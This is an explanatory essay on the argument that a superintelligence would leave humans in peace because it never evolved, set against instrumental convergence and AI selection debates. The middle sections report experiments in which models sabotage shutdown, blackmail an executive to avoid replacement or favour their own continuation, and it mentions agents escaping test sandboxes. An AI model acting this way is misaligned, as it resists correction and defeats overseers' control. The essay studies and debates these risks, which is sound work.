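# Would a superintelligence be peaceful because it has no need to compete with humans for resources?

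## What is the argument that a superintelligence would leave humans in peace?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain, including scientific work and long-range planning. Nobody has built one. People who study the possibility disagree about whether it would endanger humanity, and much of the disagreement is about whether a machine that could push humans aside would have any reason to do so.

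Animals fight over food, territory and mates because their ancestors competed with others to survive and reproduce, and the winners passed on the traits that made them fight. A machine has no such ancestors. The peace argument is that a superintelligence would therefore have no quarrel with humans and little use for what they own, so it would leave them alone.

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. If someone saves money to buy a house because she wants a quiet life, the quiet life is her final goal, and saving and buying the house are instrumental goals. Reproductive pressure is selection that favours whatever leaves more copies of itself. Indifference means giving no weight to what happens to humans, and hostility means giving it negative weight. Restraint means not taking what one could take,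 for whatever reason. When writers in this debate say that a machine "wants" something, they usually mean that it steers towards that outcome, and the argument does not depend on whether the machine feels anything.

### How the argument developed

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, traces takeover scenarios to "the fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power" in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*. He thinks people make this mistake because they confuse two traits that "just happened to come bundled in Homo sapiens" through natural selection. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know, and they are also ambitious, but a single case is weak evidence that the two traits always occur together. Elsewhere, Pinker calls AI dystopias the projection of "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence.

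The ArtsJournal passage also contains a separate argument about competence. A well-known thought experiment imagines a machine so intent on making paperclips that it turns people into paperclips too. Pinker replies that such a system would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and put it in charge. This is a claim about what engineers would build, so its truth doesn't depend on whether intelligence and ambition go together.

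The fullest statement of the argument is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook and had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind current AI. The article starts with two films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL, turns on its crew to save itself, and in *The Terminator*, Skynet starts a nuclear war. LeCun and Zador say both plots rest on the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive.

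LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so it helps achieve a goal but doesn't determine what the goal is. They argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. We conflate the two because, among primates, intelligence helped individuals win rank, and rank helped them leave offspring. Natural selection built the goals of survival and propagation into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms as instincts. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that in them "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and the intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

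LeCun and Zador argue that observations of other intelligent animals suggest that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though rival males occasionally fight over them. The elephants are the strongest evidence because the males and females belong to the same species and are presumably about equally intelligent.

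They do not conclude that AI is safe. They expect people to turn it into weapons, and they cite a prediction that 47 percent of US jobs may eventually disappear. At worst, they write, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but even then "the robots will remain under our command".

LeCun has kept to a stronger conclusion than peace, which is that AI will remain subordinate to humans. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported a later social media post in which he agreed that AI will one day surpass humans in every domain but predicted that humans will stay on top, with AI as a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". In the outlet's paraphrase, humans and AI would live in symbiosis because nobody designs AI to fight for the same resources as humans, and neither survival nor reproduction is its primary goal. Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* covered another post, in which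 LeCun wrote that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, he compared future AI systems to a staff of research assistants who may be better than the scientists they work for, and said "we will still be their boss".

These statements combine two claims. The first is that a machine lacks the drive to dominate because it never evolved, and the second is that engineers will give it a drive to obey. The argument that a superintelligence would be peaceful needs only the first claim, so it would apply even to a machine that nobody controls. The second claim holds only if engineers succeed in building that drive.

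Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* presents the version of the argument that relies most on evolution. Its author proposes that whether to fear a machine that surpasses humans on every level depends on whether it evolved through natural selection. The essay partly responds to what the AI researcher Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem, the worry that humans could end up at the mercy of a superintelligence as gorillas are now at ours. The author answers that gorillas and humans are both products of selection, which by default breeds selfishness and aggression. Two equally smart entities can have quite different aims, or no aims at all, and "just idly sit there, doing nothing". Peace therefore depends on how AI is developed. The author accepts that selection can work on software, thinks that AI development so far resembles dog breeding more than life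 in the wild, and warns that breeding machines in blind competition with each other would be a terrible idea.

Few defenders predict only that a superintelligence would leave humans alone; most predict a servant or, as this author does, a guardian. A reader's comment under the Human Progress essay comes closer to predicting only peace. The reader recalls writing in the late 1970s that humans and computers have different "diets", carbon for humans and silicon and metal for computers, and are therefore "likely to remain synergistic rather than competitive". This is an ecological argument that two species can share a habitat if they eat different things. Bess (2020) offers a fictional example of the same outcome, but no reason to expect it. *Plan B for Strong AI* describes Tóngzhì, an android Bess invented for one of his chapters, as a kind of demigod with a natural inclination "toward peaceful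 coexistence with the rest of the planet". Bess says he was deliberately avoiding the stock image of malicious AI.

Both of the argument's best-known defenders restated their position in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, written for a Korean news site, 박 (2026) reported that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October, called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not smart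 enough to control humanity. The Seoul remark is about what today's systems can do, so it has no bearing on how a superintelligence, which is capable by definition, would behave.

Pinker restated his argument in an open letter to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a public debate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese report on the letter, he still holds that scenarios like the paperclip machine rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. He also admits that he underrated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight to deal with them.

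The letter also contains Pinker's objection to the idea of superintelligence itself. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans and beyond, because any system is good at some problems and poor at others. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the word is imprecise, and that the same process will at some point carry AI past humans. The argument for peace doesn't depend on who is right, because it starts from the premise that a superintelligence may arrive and concerns only how it would treat people.

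### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers sets the whole argument out as a list. Assembled from their statements, with the gaps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Aggression over resources comes from selection. Creatures fight for what others have because fighting helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. AI systems did not undergo such selection, and they will not undergo it in future.
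3. Without that history, an AI system has no reason to want what humans have.
4. What it does need is plentiful, or it can get it without conflict.
5. So a superintelligence will let humans live.

Premise 1 is a claim about biology, and Pinker, LeCun and Zador all rely on it. Premise 2 combines a claim about the past with a forecast, and someone could accept the claim about the past but doubt the forecast. Most of the Human Progress essay is about the forecast.

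The argument depends most on premise 3. Accepting it means inferring, from the origin of a particular motive in animals, that machines will have no motive with the same effect. This requires believing that reproductive pressure is the only thing that gives an agent a reason to want another's land or energy, or at least the only thing that would apply to an AI.

Premise 4 is needed only because premise 3 has exceptions, since a machine plainly needs chips, electricity and a place to put them. Defenders reply that these needs overlap little with human ones, or that there is enough for everybody. They can add that leaving things as they are usually takes less effort than clearing them away. The line about resources in LeCun's apex-species post belongs under this premise, as does the remark about diets. Some defenders would replace premise 4 with the claim that a superintelligence would do better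 by trading with humans than by robbing them, or that it would come to accept live and let live as a moral rule.

### Would not hate, would not need, would not take

People who make the argument informally tend to treat three conclusions as one: that a superintelligence would not hate us, that it would not need what we have, and that it would not take what we have. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

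The engineers who plan a motorway bear no grudge against ants, and most of them never think about ants at all. But if the best route crosses a field with an anthill in it, the diggers go through the anthill. The engineers don't hate the ants, but they still need the ground the ants live on. Their lack of hatred doesn't lead them to show restraint either, since they could move the road a few metres and it doesn't occur to them. If the anthill belonged to a rare, protected species, they would need the ground just as much, but they would go round it. That restraint would depend on a law, or on somebody who cared about ants.

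A commenter in *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a forum thread about LeCun's apex-species post, makes a similar point about ants in the kitchen. People have no instinct to poison ants, and most probably take no pleasure in it, but they still do it quite effectively. Singularity Weblog's *How Humanity Might Co-Exist with Artificial Superintelligence* says a superintelligence might be to humans what humans are to a jellyfish with some 800 neurons, and that some people think its indifference alone could threaten us.

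A superintelligence that needed nothing from humans might still harm them. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk, raises the possibility that clean air, water or a stable climate might keep the machine from working optimally. Humans would then lose these things even though the machine did not want them for itself. In the motorway example, this corresponds to a second anthill, fifty metres from the road, that floods because the embankment has changed the drainage.

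The four premises do not support the three conclusions equally. Premises 1 and 2 support the conclusion about hatred, while 3 and 4 support the one about need. None supports the conclusion about restraint, which the argument can do without only if the claim about need holds and there are no floods. The argument directly answers fears of machines like HAL and Skynet. But *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* points out that people who fear AI have long argued that a machine could kill us without malice. Proving that it would not hate anyone therefore establishes only what they already concede.

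### The opposing thesis

The rival view starts from a premise that LeCun and Zador share, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It adds instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reasons for the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. A machine whose only final goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, which need energy and space, and it can prove none once somebody has switched it off. That goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and keep running, even though it did not evolve through competition. Instrumental convergence therefore contradicts premise 3 but is compatible with premise 1. When asked in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model,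 has a survival instinct, Hinton made this argument about any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals. *Yoshua Bengio, parrain de l'IA, met en garde contre le risque d'extinction* includes Bengio's remark that building machines far smarter than people, with preservation goals of their own, is like creating a competitor to humanity.

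## Does an AI that never evolved lack the motives that make animals fight?

### How selection produces competition

Organisms can have more offspring than their surroundings can feed. If an island has food for 100 birds, and its 100 residents raise 200 chicks before they die, only half of the chicks can live to breed. Suppose 20 of the chicks are inclined to defend a feeding patch against other birds and 180 are not. If 15 of the 20 defenders survive, 85 places remain for the other 180. Defenders then rise from 10 percent of the chicks to 15 percent of the adults. If chicks take after their parents, about 15 percent of the next generation's chicks will be defenders.

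This only works if food is scarce and the difference is heritable. If there were enough food for all 200 chicks, a bird would gain nothing by defending a patch. If chicks did not take after their parents, a bird could not pass its advantage on to them. Where both conditions have held for long enough, the animals alive today mostly descend from ancestors that secured more food than their neighbours did.

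A bird drives off an intruder because it is hungry or angry, without any thought of descendants. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the term "vicarious selectors" for feelings and reflexes that stand in for natural selection inside the animal. For example, an animal that dislikes bitterness spits out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. He explains aggression the same way. Organisms that competed for resources evolved a drive to acquire as much as possible and to keep others from it. In animals that live in groups, this drive led to dominance hierarchies, in which the strongest eats first.

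### The Hawk-Dove game

The Hawk-Dove game, a model from the work of John Maynard Smith and George Price in the early 1970s, explains why birds often don't all end up as fighters, even when defending a patch benefits them.

Two animals meet over a resource worth V, measured in extra offspring. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs C. A Dove puts on a threatening display but retreats if the other animal attacks. Two Hawks are equally likely to win V or lose C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes everything, and two Doves get half each on average. With V = 2 and C = 10, the payoffs are:

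| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk gets | (V − C)/2 = −4 | V = 2 |
| A Dove gets | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

Let p be the share of Hawks in the population. A Hawk's average payoff is p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a Dove's is (1 − p)V/2. The two are equal when p = V/C, which here is 20 percent, and both types then earn 0.8 per meeting. If Hawks make up 10 percent, a Hawk earns 1.4 and a Dove 0.9, so Hawks become more common. If they make up half, a Hawk loses 1 on average while a Dove gains 0.5, so Hawks become rarer. The share of Hawks therefore returns to 20 percent from either side.

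At that point, only 4 percent of meetings are between two Hawks. Every animal would do better if all were Doves, each gaining 1 per meeting, but a single Hawk among them would gain 2 per meeting, and its descendants would spread.

How often evolved animals fight depends on the value of the prize (V) and the cost of fighting (C). Half the population fights when V is 5 and C is 10, but only a tenth does when V is 2 and C is 20. The formula is less reassuring about unequal contests, because fighting is always the better strategy when V is greater than C, and a superintelligence might risk very little by taking something from humans. But V and C are measured in offspring, which an AI doesn't have, so the reasoning applies to an AI only if it has something else to gain.

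### Heylighen's argument from self-maintenance

Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that current AI has nothing to gain for itself. He builds on LeCun and Zador's argument in Scientific American with an account of why organisms need a survival instinct.

A living body constantly rebuilds its own parts. To do this, it has to take in food and oxygen or sunlight and get rid of waste, and it dies if this exchange stops. Heylighen thinks all value originates here, because things are good or bad for an organism depending on whether they sustain or threaten the exchange. Natural selection then turned the need to maintain it into an inner drive to survive, grow and reproduce.

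A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces answers to prompts rather than producing itself. The staff and equipment of a data centre provide its electricity, and the supply plays no part in the model's decisions. Heylighen writes that if the power failed, the AI would stop without trying to restore it. Between prompts the model does nothing, so it has no ongoing process to defend. He thinks giving it a robot body wouldn't change much, since a robot only needs to recharge its batteries.

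Heylighen accepts that AI systems undergo a kind of selection, but he thinks it favours usefulness, because people keep the technologies that help them and drop the others. He expects this to make AI submissive, even sycophantic, and he worries more about chatbots that confirm people's delusions than about chatbots that seize power.

The argument depends on how a system works as well as on its origin, so it could stop being true of AI even though AI never evolved. It describes a chatbot well, but it would not describe an agent that rents its own servers with money it earns, because that agent would have to plan for its electricity supply. Heylighen also uses the limits of computation to argue that such planning would not lead to a pursuit of power.

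### What training and human text can put back

Heylighen himself compares reinforcement learning to the trial and error behind evolution, because responses that earn a reward become more frequent and unsuccessful ones fade. His critics can accept the comparison but question whether this process favours usefulness. When developers train a model on automatically scored maths or coding problems, the training reinforces whatever behaviour gets the problem finished. If an interrupted attempt earns nothing, training could strengthen a habit of working around interruptions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, suggested that this kind of training partly caused the resistance to shutdown it had observed.

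Training on human approval may have a similar effect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. This finding counts against Heylighen's expectation that such training will produce submission, but it rests on questionnaire answers from models that are now very old.

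Language models also learn from text by people, who did evolve. To predict that text, a model has to predict what frightened, ambitious and jealous people write, and it may carry some of those patterns into its own behaviour, along with kinder ones. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California experiments in which AI models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the human urge to protect loved ones and even strangers.

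Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment Pretraining* that text can have this kind of influence, at least when the text is about AI. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the amount of training text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which served a goal such as self-preservation or gaining resources at the expense of what the developers wanted. The model trained on ordinary web text chose that option 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, along with fiction about evil machines, lowered the rate to 31 percent. Adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent.

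A model guessing between the two options would score 50 percent, so the 45 percent isn't evidence of a strong drive. The differences between the models are more informative, and they also appeared on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, where the models scored 40, 22 and 6 percent. After further training as assistants, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples still scored 9 percent, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers did not remove text about human rivalry, so the experiment can't show how much rivalry a model learns from such text.

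Like the theorem-proving machine, an agent with a long task might also protect itself so that it can finish the task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives this as the main reason to expect AI systems to protect themselves. The paper adds that people might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself, either because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity or because they want a more human-like companion.

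### Do trained models protect themselves?

Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could carry on. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

Researchers at Google then ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that compliance depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. By their strict standard, the model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so even stopping to save its answers counted as a failure. Gemini complied in 7 percent of runs when it had no warning about a shutdown, and in 84 percent when it was warned and told to comply. Compliance reached 100 percent, over 1,000 runs, when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the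 maths. It stayed at 100 percent when the researchers added that the model would be wiped and replaced, although a strong survival drive should have lowered it.

The result leaves open how worried to be. Gemini resisted because it had a task to finish, and people who believe in instrumental convergence think a machine can have that motive without a survival instinct. They doubt that developers can foresee every situation and write a rule for it. But if a model reliably follows a general rule that some instructions override its task, developers can control this kind of motive by stating their priorities. Palisade's clearer prompts reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

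Conflicting instructions can't explain every case. In an Anthropic experiment, models working for a fictional company learned that a newer system was about to replace them and that they could blackmail the executive responsible. Most resorted to blackmail even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would pursue the same aims. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes described self-preservation as critical, expressed distrust of the executive's assurances, or treated their own survival as good for the company. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Anthropic has not seen such blackmail in real use.

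*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for inconsistency instead of asking them what they want. The researchers showed each model the test scores of an installed AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered once as the installed system and once as the replacement, and the researchers counted how often it favoured the system it was playing.

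The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40 percent. A model answering at random would score 25 percent, but it would also vote against its own role equally often, which the models almost never did. They cited switching costs and operational risks when they were in the installed role but dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. The bias was worst when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, a gap small enough to argue about.

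Changing the prompt's wording changed these figures considerably. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had a rate of 76.6 percent. The rate fell to 67.9 percent when the prompt described the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and to 32.1 percent when it told the model to accept replacement. Telling the model that the researchers would compare its answers with a competitor's raised the rate to 81.4 percent, so rivalry had some effect, but much less than a direct instruction. Reasoning at length before answering also lowered the rate, to 33.2 percent in a reasoning version of the same model.

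Another test used real names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, although Claude's scores were better than its own. In an animal this would look like favouring relatives. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether the preference comes from what the model has read about product families or from deliberate tuning by its developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost anything, including weaker models, so its low score may reflect deference more than good judgement.

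These results measure choices in made-up scenarios, and the researchers say they do not reveal motives. Much of the behavior could be role-play, since giving a model the role of the installed system can also lead it to argue for that system. Newer models have since replaced the most recent ones in the study, GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 family, and may behave differently.

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed what models would protect by teaching them to use "I" for different things. They fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues in which the assistant identified itself with one thing: its weights (the numbers that training sets), the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They filtered out any statement of a wish, intention or value judgement. Learning "I am my weights" made models reject a proposal to delete those weights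 45 percentage points more often. The increase was 52 points for the running process and 8 points for the goal, while resistance to other changes mostly fell.

The same training affected how models responded to copies. Models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74 percent of the time if an identical copy would take over, but 18 percent of the time if the successor was unrelated. They also approved making an extra copy of themselves 53 percent of the time, up from 15 percent before the training, even though the copy would not help with the task.

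Hao and Ho found that training on 1,200 short dialogues was enough to change what the models protected, which is evidence against a fixed survival instinct. An animal can't redefine itself in this way, because selection has tied its fear of death to one body. But the study also shows that a model can favour its own survival and copying without having evolved or been given a goal that requires them. The choices were hypothetical and each version was trained only once, so nobody knows whether the effect would carry over into action.

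### What the missing history removes

Natural selection rewards doing better than others. On the crowded island, each bird that starves leaves a place for another, which can make rank worth fighting for. In special circumstances, selection can even favour what biologists call spite, which is harming a rival at a cost to oneself. Most AI training instead scores a model's answer against a test or a person's judgement, and the model's score does not rise when a human fails. Training in which systems play against each other for a fixed prize would be an exception.

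There is therefore little reason to expect an AI to start with a desire to outrank humans or see them suffer, and the experiments show no sign of one. This supports the peace argument's claim about hatred. But an AI might still copy rivalry from human text. It might also protect itself or take things from people because a task required it, just as models with no hostility towards anyone resisted shutdown to finish their maths.

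An AI that never evolved would also lack some of the motives that keep animals from fighting. In the Hawk-Dove example, the risk of injury keeps 80 percent of the animals from fighting. Selection produced fear of pain and attachment to kin as well as rage, and Heylighen observes that organisms have many evolved values that hold one another in check. A machine that never evolved would have no inborn aggression, fear or sympathy, so its restraint would have to come from somewhere else. Heylighen thinks that models learn it from human writing, along with everything else.

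## Would AI systems stay free of selection?

Premise 2 of the peace argument includes the forecast that AI systems will not undergo the kind of selection that shaped animals. But natural selection does not require bodies, genes or a wish to reproduce. Whether it applies to AI depends on how people, and perhaps later AI systems themselves, copy, change and discard models.

### Lewontin's three conditions

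In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ from one another, those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in these respects. When all three conditions hold, traits that lead to faster reproduction become more common.

Companies train different AI models, and their customers adapt a single model in many ways, by training it further on their own data or giving it different standing instructions. But the copies of one model that a company runs side by side all have the same weights. Selection can therefore act on the differences between models and between customised versions, but there is almost no variation among identical copies for it to act on.

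AI systems also show heredity, since a customised model keeps most of what the original had learned. The main statement of the case that AI will evolve is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch usually inherits something, because developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked last time.

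Models also differ in how much they spread. If customers like a model, its developer runs it on more servers and builds the next version on it, and competitors imitate it. If they don't, the developer withdraws it. This can happen even if the model has no goal of spreading. Hendrycks compares it to the history of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to a competing browser.

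AI systems are already under selection by Lewontin's definition, so premise 2 is false if "selection" has that meaning. Defenders of the peace argument need the narrower claim that AI will stay free of the kind of selection that produces aggression over resources.

### How a small growth advantage takes over

Suppose 1 percent of all AI agents belong to a variant whose numbers grow by 20 percent a period, while the numbers of the other agents grow by 10 percent. Perhaps the variant is cheaper to run, or its users find it more trouble to switch off. The ratio of the variant to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, every period. The two groups are equal in size after n periods, where

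(1.2/1.1)ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 52.8.

| Periods | Variant's share of all agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 25 | 8.2% |
| 50 | 44% |
| 53 | 50.4% |
| 100 | 98.4% |

The variant becomes the majority after 53 periods, which is a little over four years if a period is a month and less than two months if it is a day. This happens though no agent wants to reproduce or does anything to the others, and the agents without the variant also keep growing in number.

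People can stop this if they notice it. Removing one in twelve of the variant's members each period would cancel its advantage, because 1.2 × 11/12 = 1.1. Removing more would shrink its share. Much of the debate about AI evolution is about whether people will be able and willing to remove such variants.

### Hendrycks's case that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He also argues that competition between companies and between states may make selection a dominant force in AI development by weakening the safety measures that would otherwise limit it. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others, even if the system has no bad intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered. The mothers are then ready to mate again sooner, so the males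 that do this leave more offspring.

He illustrates the argument with a story about companies that give AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with rules. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to get better results. Competitors copy it or lose business. Meanwhile, months of checks turn up no problems, so companies drop the checks to save money and give the agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, with each generation taking minutes, and the original designers' intentions stop mattering.

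Self-preservation can spread in the same way. Hendrycks imagines one AI that is easy to deactivate and another so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would cause chaos. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so more systems like the second remain, even if neither has a goal of staying on.

Some animals evolved to be generous, but Hendrycks doubts that this will help humans. Selection can favour helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, so an AI that evolved to favour its relatives would favour other AIs.

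His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up safety for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that replaced such programs are far more capable, but even their makers don't fully understand them. This shows that developers will sacrifice transparency to get ahead, but it isn't evidence that the systems have become more selfish. The story about the two companies also depends on how often lawbreakers get caught and how severe the consequences are. If a single scandal can ruin a company, it may do better with the more scrupulous agent.

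Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also broad. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. Under that definition, an AI could be selfish and still do what its owner asks, so selection for selfishness would not necessarily produce an AI that defies people.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that selection can just as well produce docility. Both are philosophers. Boudry has written on biological and cultural evolution, and Friederich works on AI safety. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and dogs that attack humans are killed or kept from breeding. This has made many breeds meek and obedient.

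On this view, the key factor is who controls reproduction. In domestication, people decide which animals breed, whereas in blind selection nobody decides, and whatever is best at surviving and reproducing spreads. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between the two. They say he uses a broad definition of natural selection, which covers dog breeding, to show that AI will be subject to it, and then predicts results typical only of blind selection.

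So far, AI is domesticated in this sense. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release. GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They add that AI development fits Darwinian evolution poorly in other ways, because companies borrow ideas from each other and engineers make large, planned changes, while animals mostly inherit their traits from their parents and change in small steps.

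They do not claim that domesticated AI is safe. The outcome depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to argue that commercial pressure need not push AI developers into producing something none of them wants. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline that neglects it can go under. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades despite competition. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because a general-purpose system can fail in many ways and engineers don't understand its inner workings.

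They answer the problem of understanding by noting that farmers bred plants and animals for most of history without knowing about genes. But they add that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous. Farmers could select only for traits they could observe. AI developers have the same limit. They can reject a model that behaves badly in tests, but may keep one that would behave badly only in situations they didn't test.

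A model that understood how its developers were selecting it might also hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would need to have selfish aims already, so deception can't explain where they came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but selfishness could have other sources. Hao and Ho's fine-tuning, for example, made models more protective of themselves and readier to approve extra copies. If training introduced a tendency like this by accident, selection would only have to preserve it. Boudry and Friederich would still ask why developers wouldn't notice the tendency growing from one generation of models to the next, and nobody has yet shown that developers would miss it.

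### The argument about evolvable AI

The dispute resumed in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without anyone directing it. This is close to the distinction between domestication and blind selection. The three researchers think current research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios, and they consider the comparison with farm animals too reassuring.

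Farmers selected cows for the taste of their milk and maize for the size of its stalks, and neither trait made them harder to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets humans control other species. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster without being any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that writes software and works on other people's computers could use the same skills to get around restrictions, so chess is weak evidence about how such agents will behave.

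Müller and his co-authors also object that control over AI is not centralised. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and pass it on. Even if the original developer selected for docility, later users might select for the ability to hold people's attention, evade filters or attack computer systems. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. He regards a model that criminals have adapted for attacks as a product of human malice rather than blind evolution. This is a fair point about the cause, but it doesn't answer the objection to premise 2. If criminals selected models for how well they survived attempts to delete them, they would get models that are good at surviving, whether or not the selection was blind.

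The two sides disagree even about individual systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new agent does better. Because the agents work on their own code, they can also become better at improving themselves. Müller and his co-authors see the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry classes it as breeding because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce successors. He is right about who sets the criteria, but the tests measure how well agents fix bugs and solve programming problems, not how docile they are.

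After Boudry published a short version of his criticism in the same journal, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong. They reasoned that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. If customers then use the model for 10 million tasks, they can expect about 100 failures.

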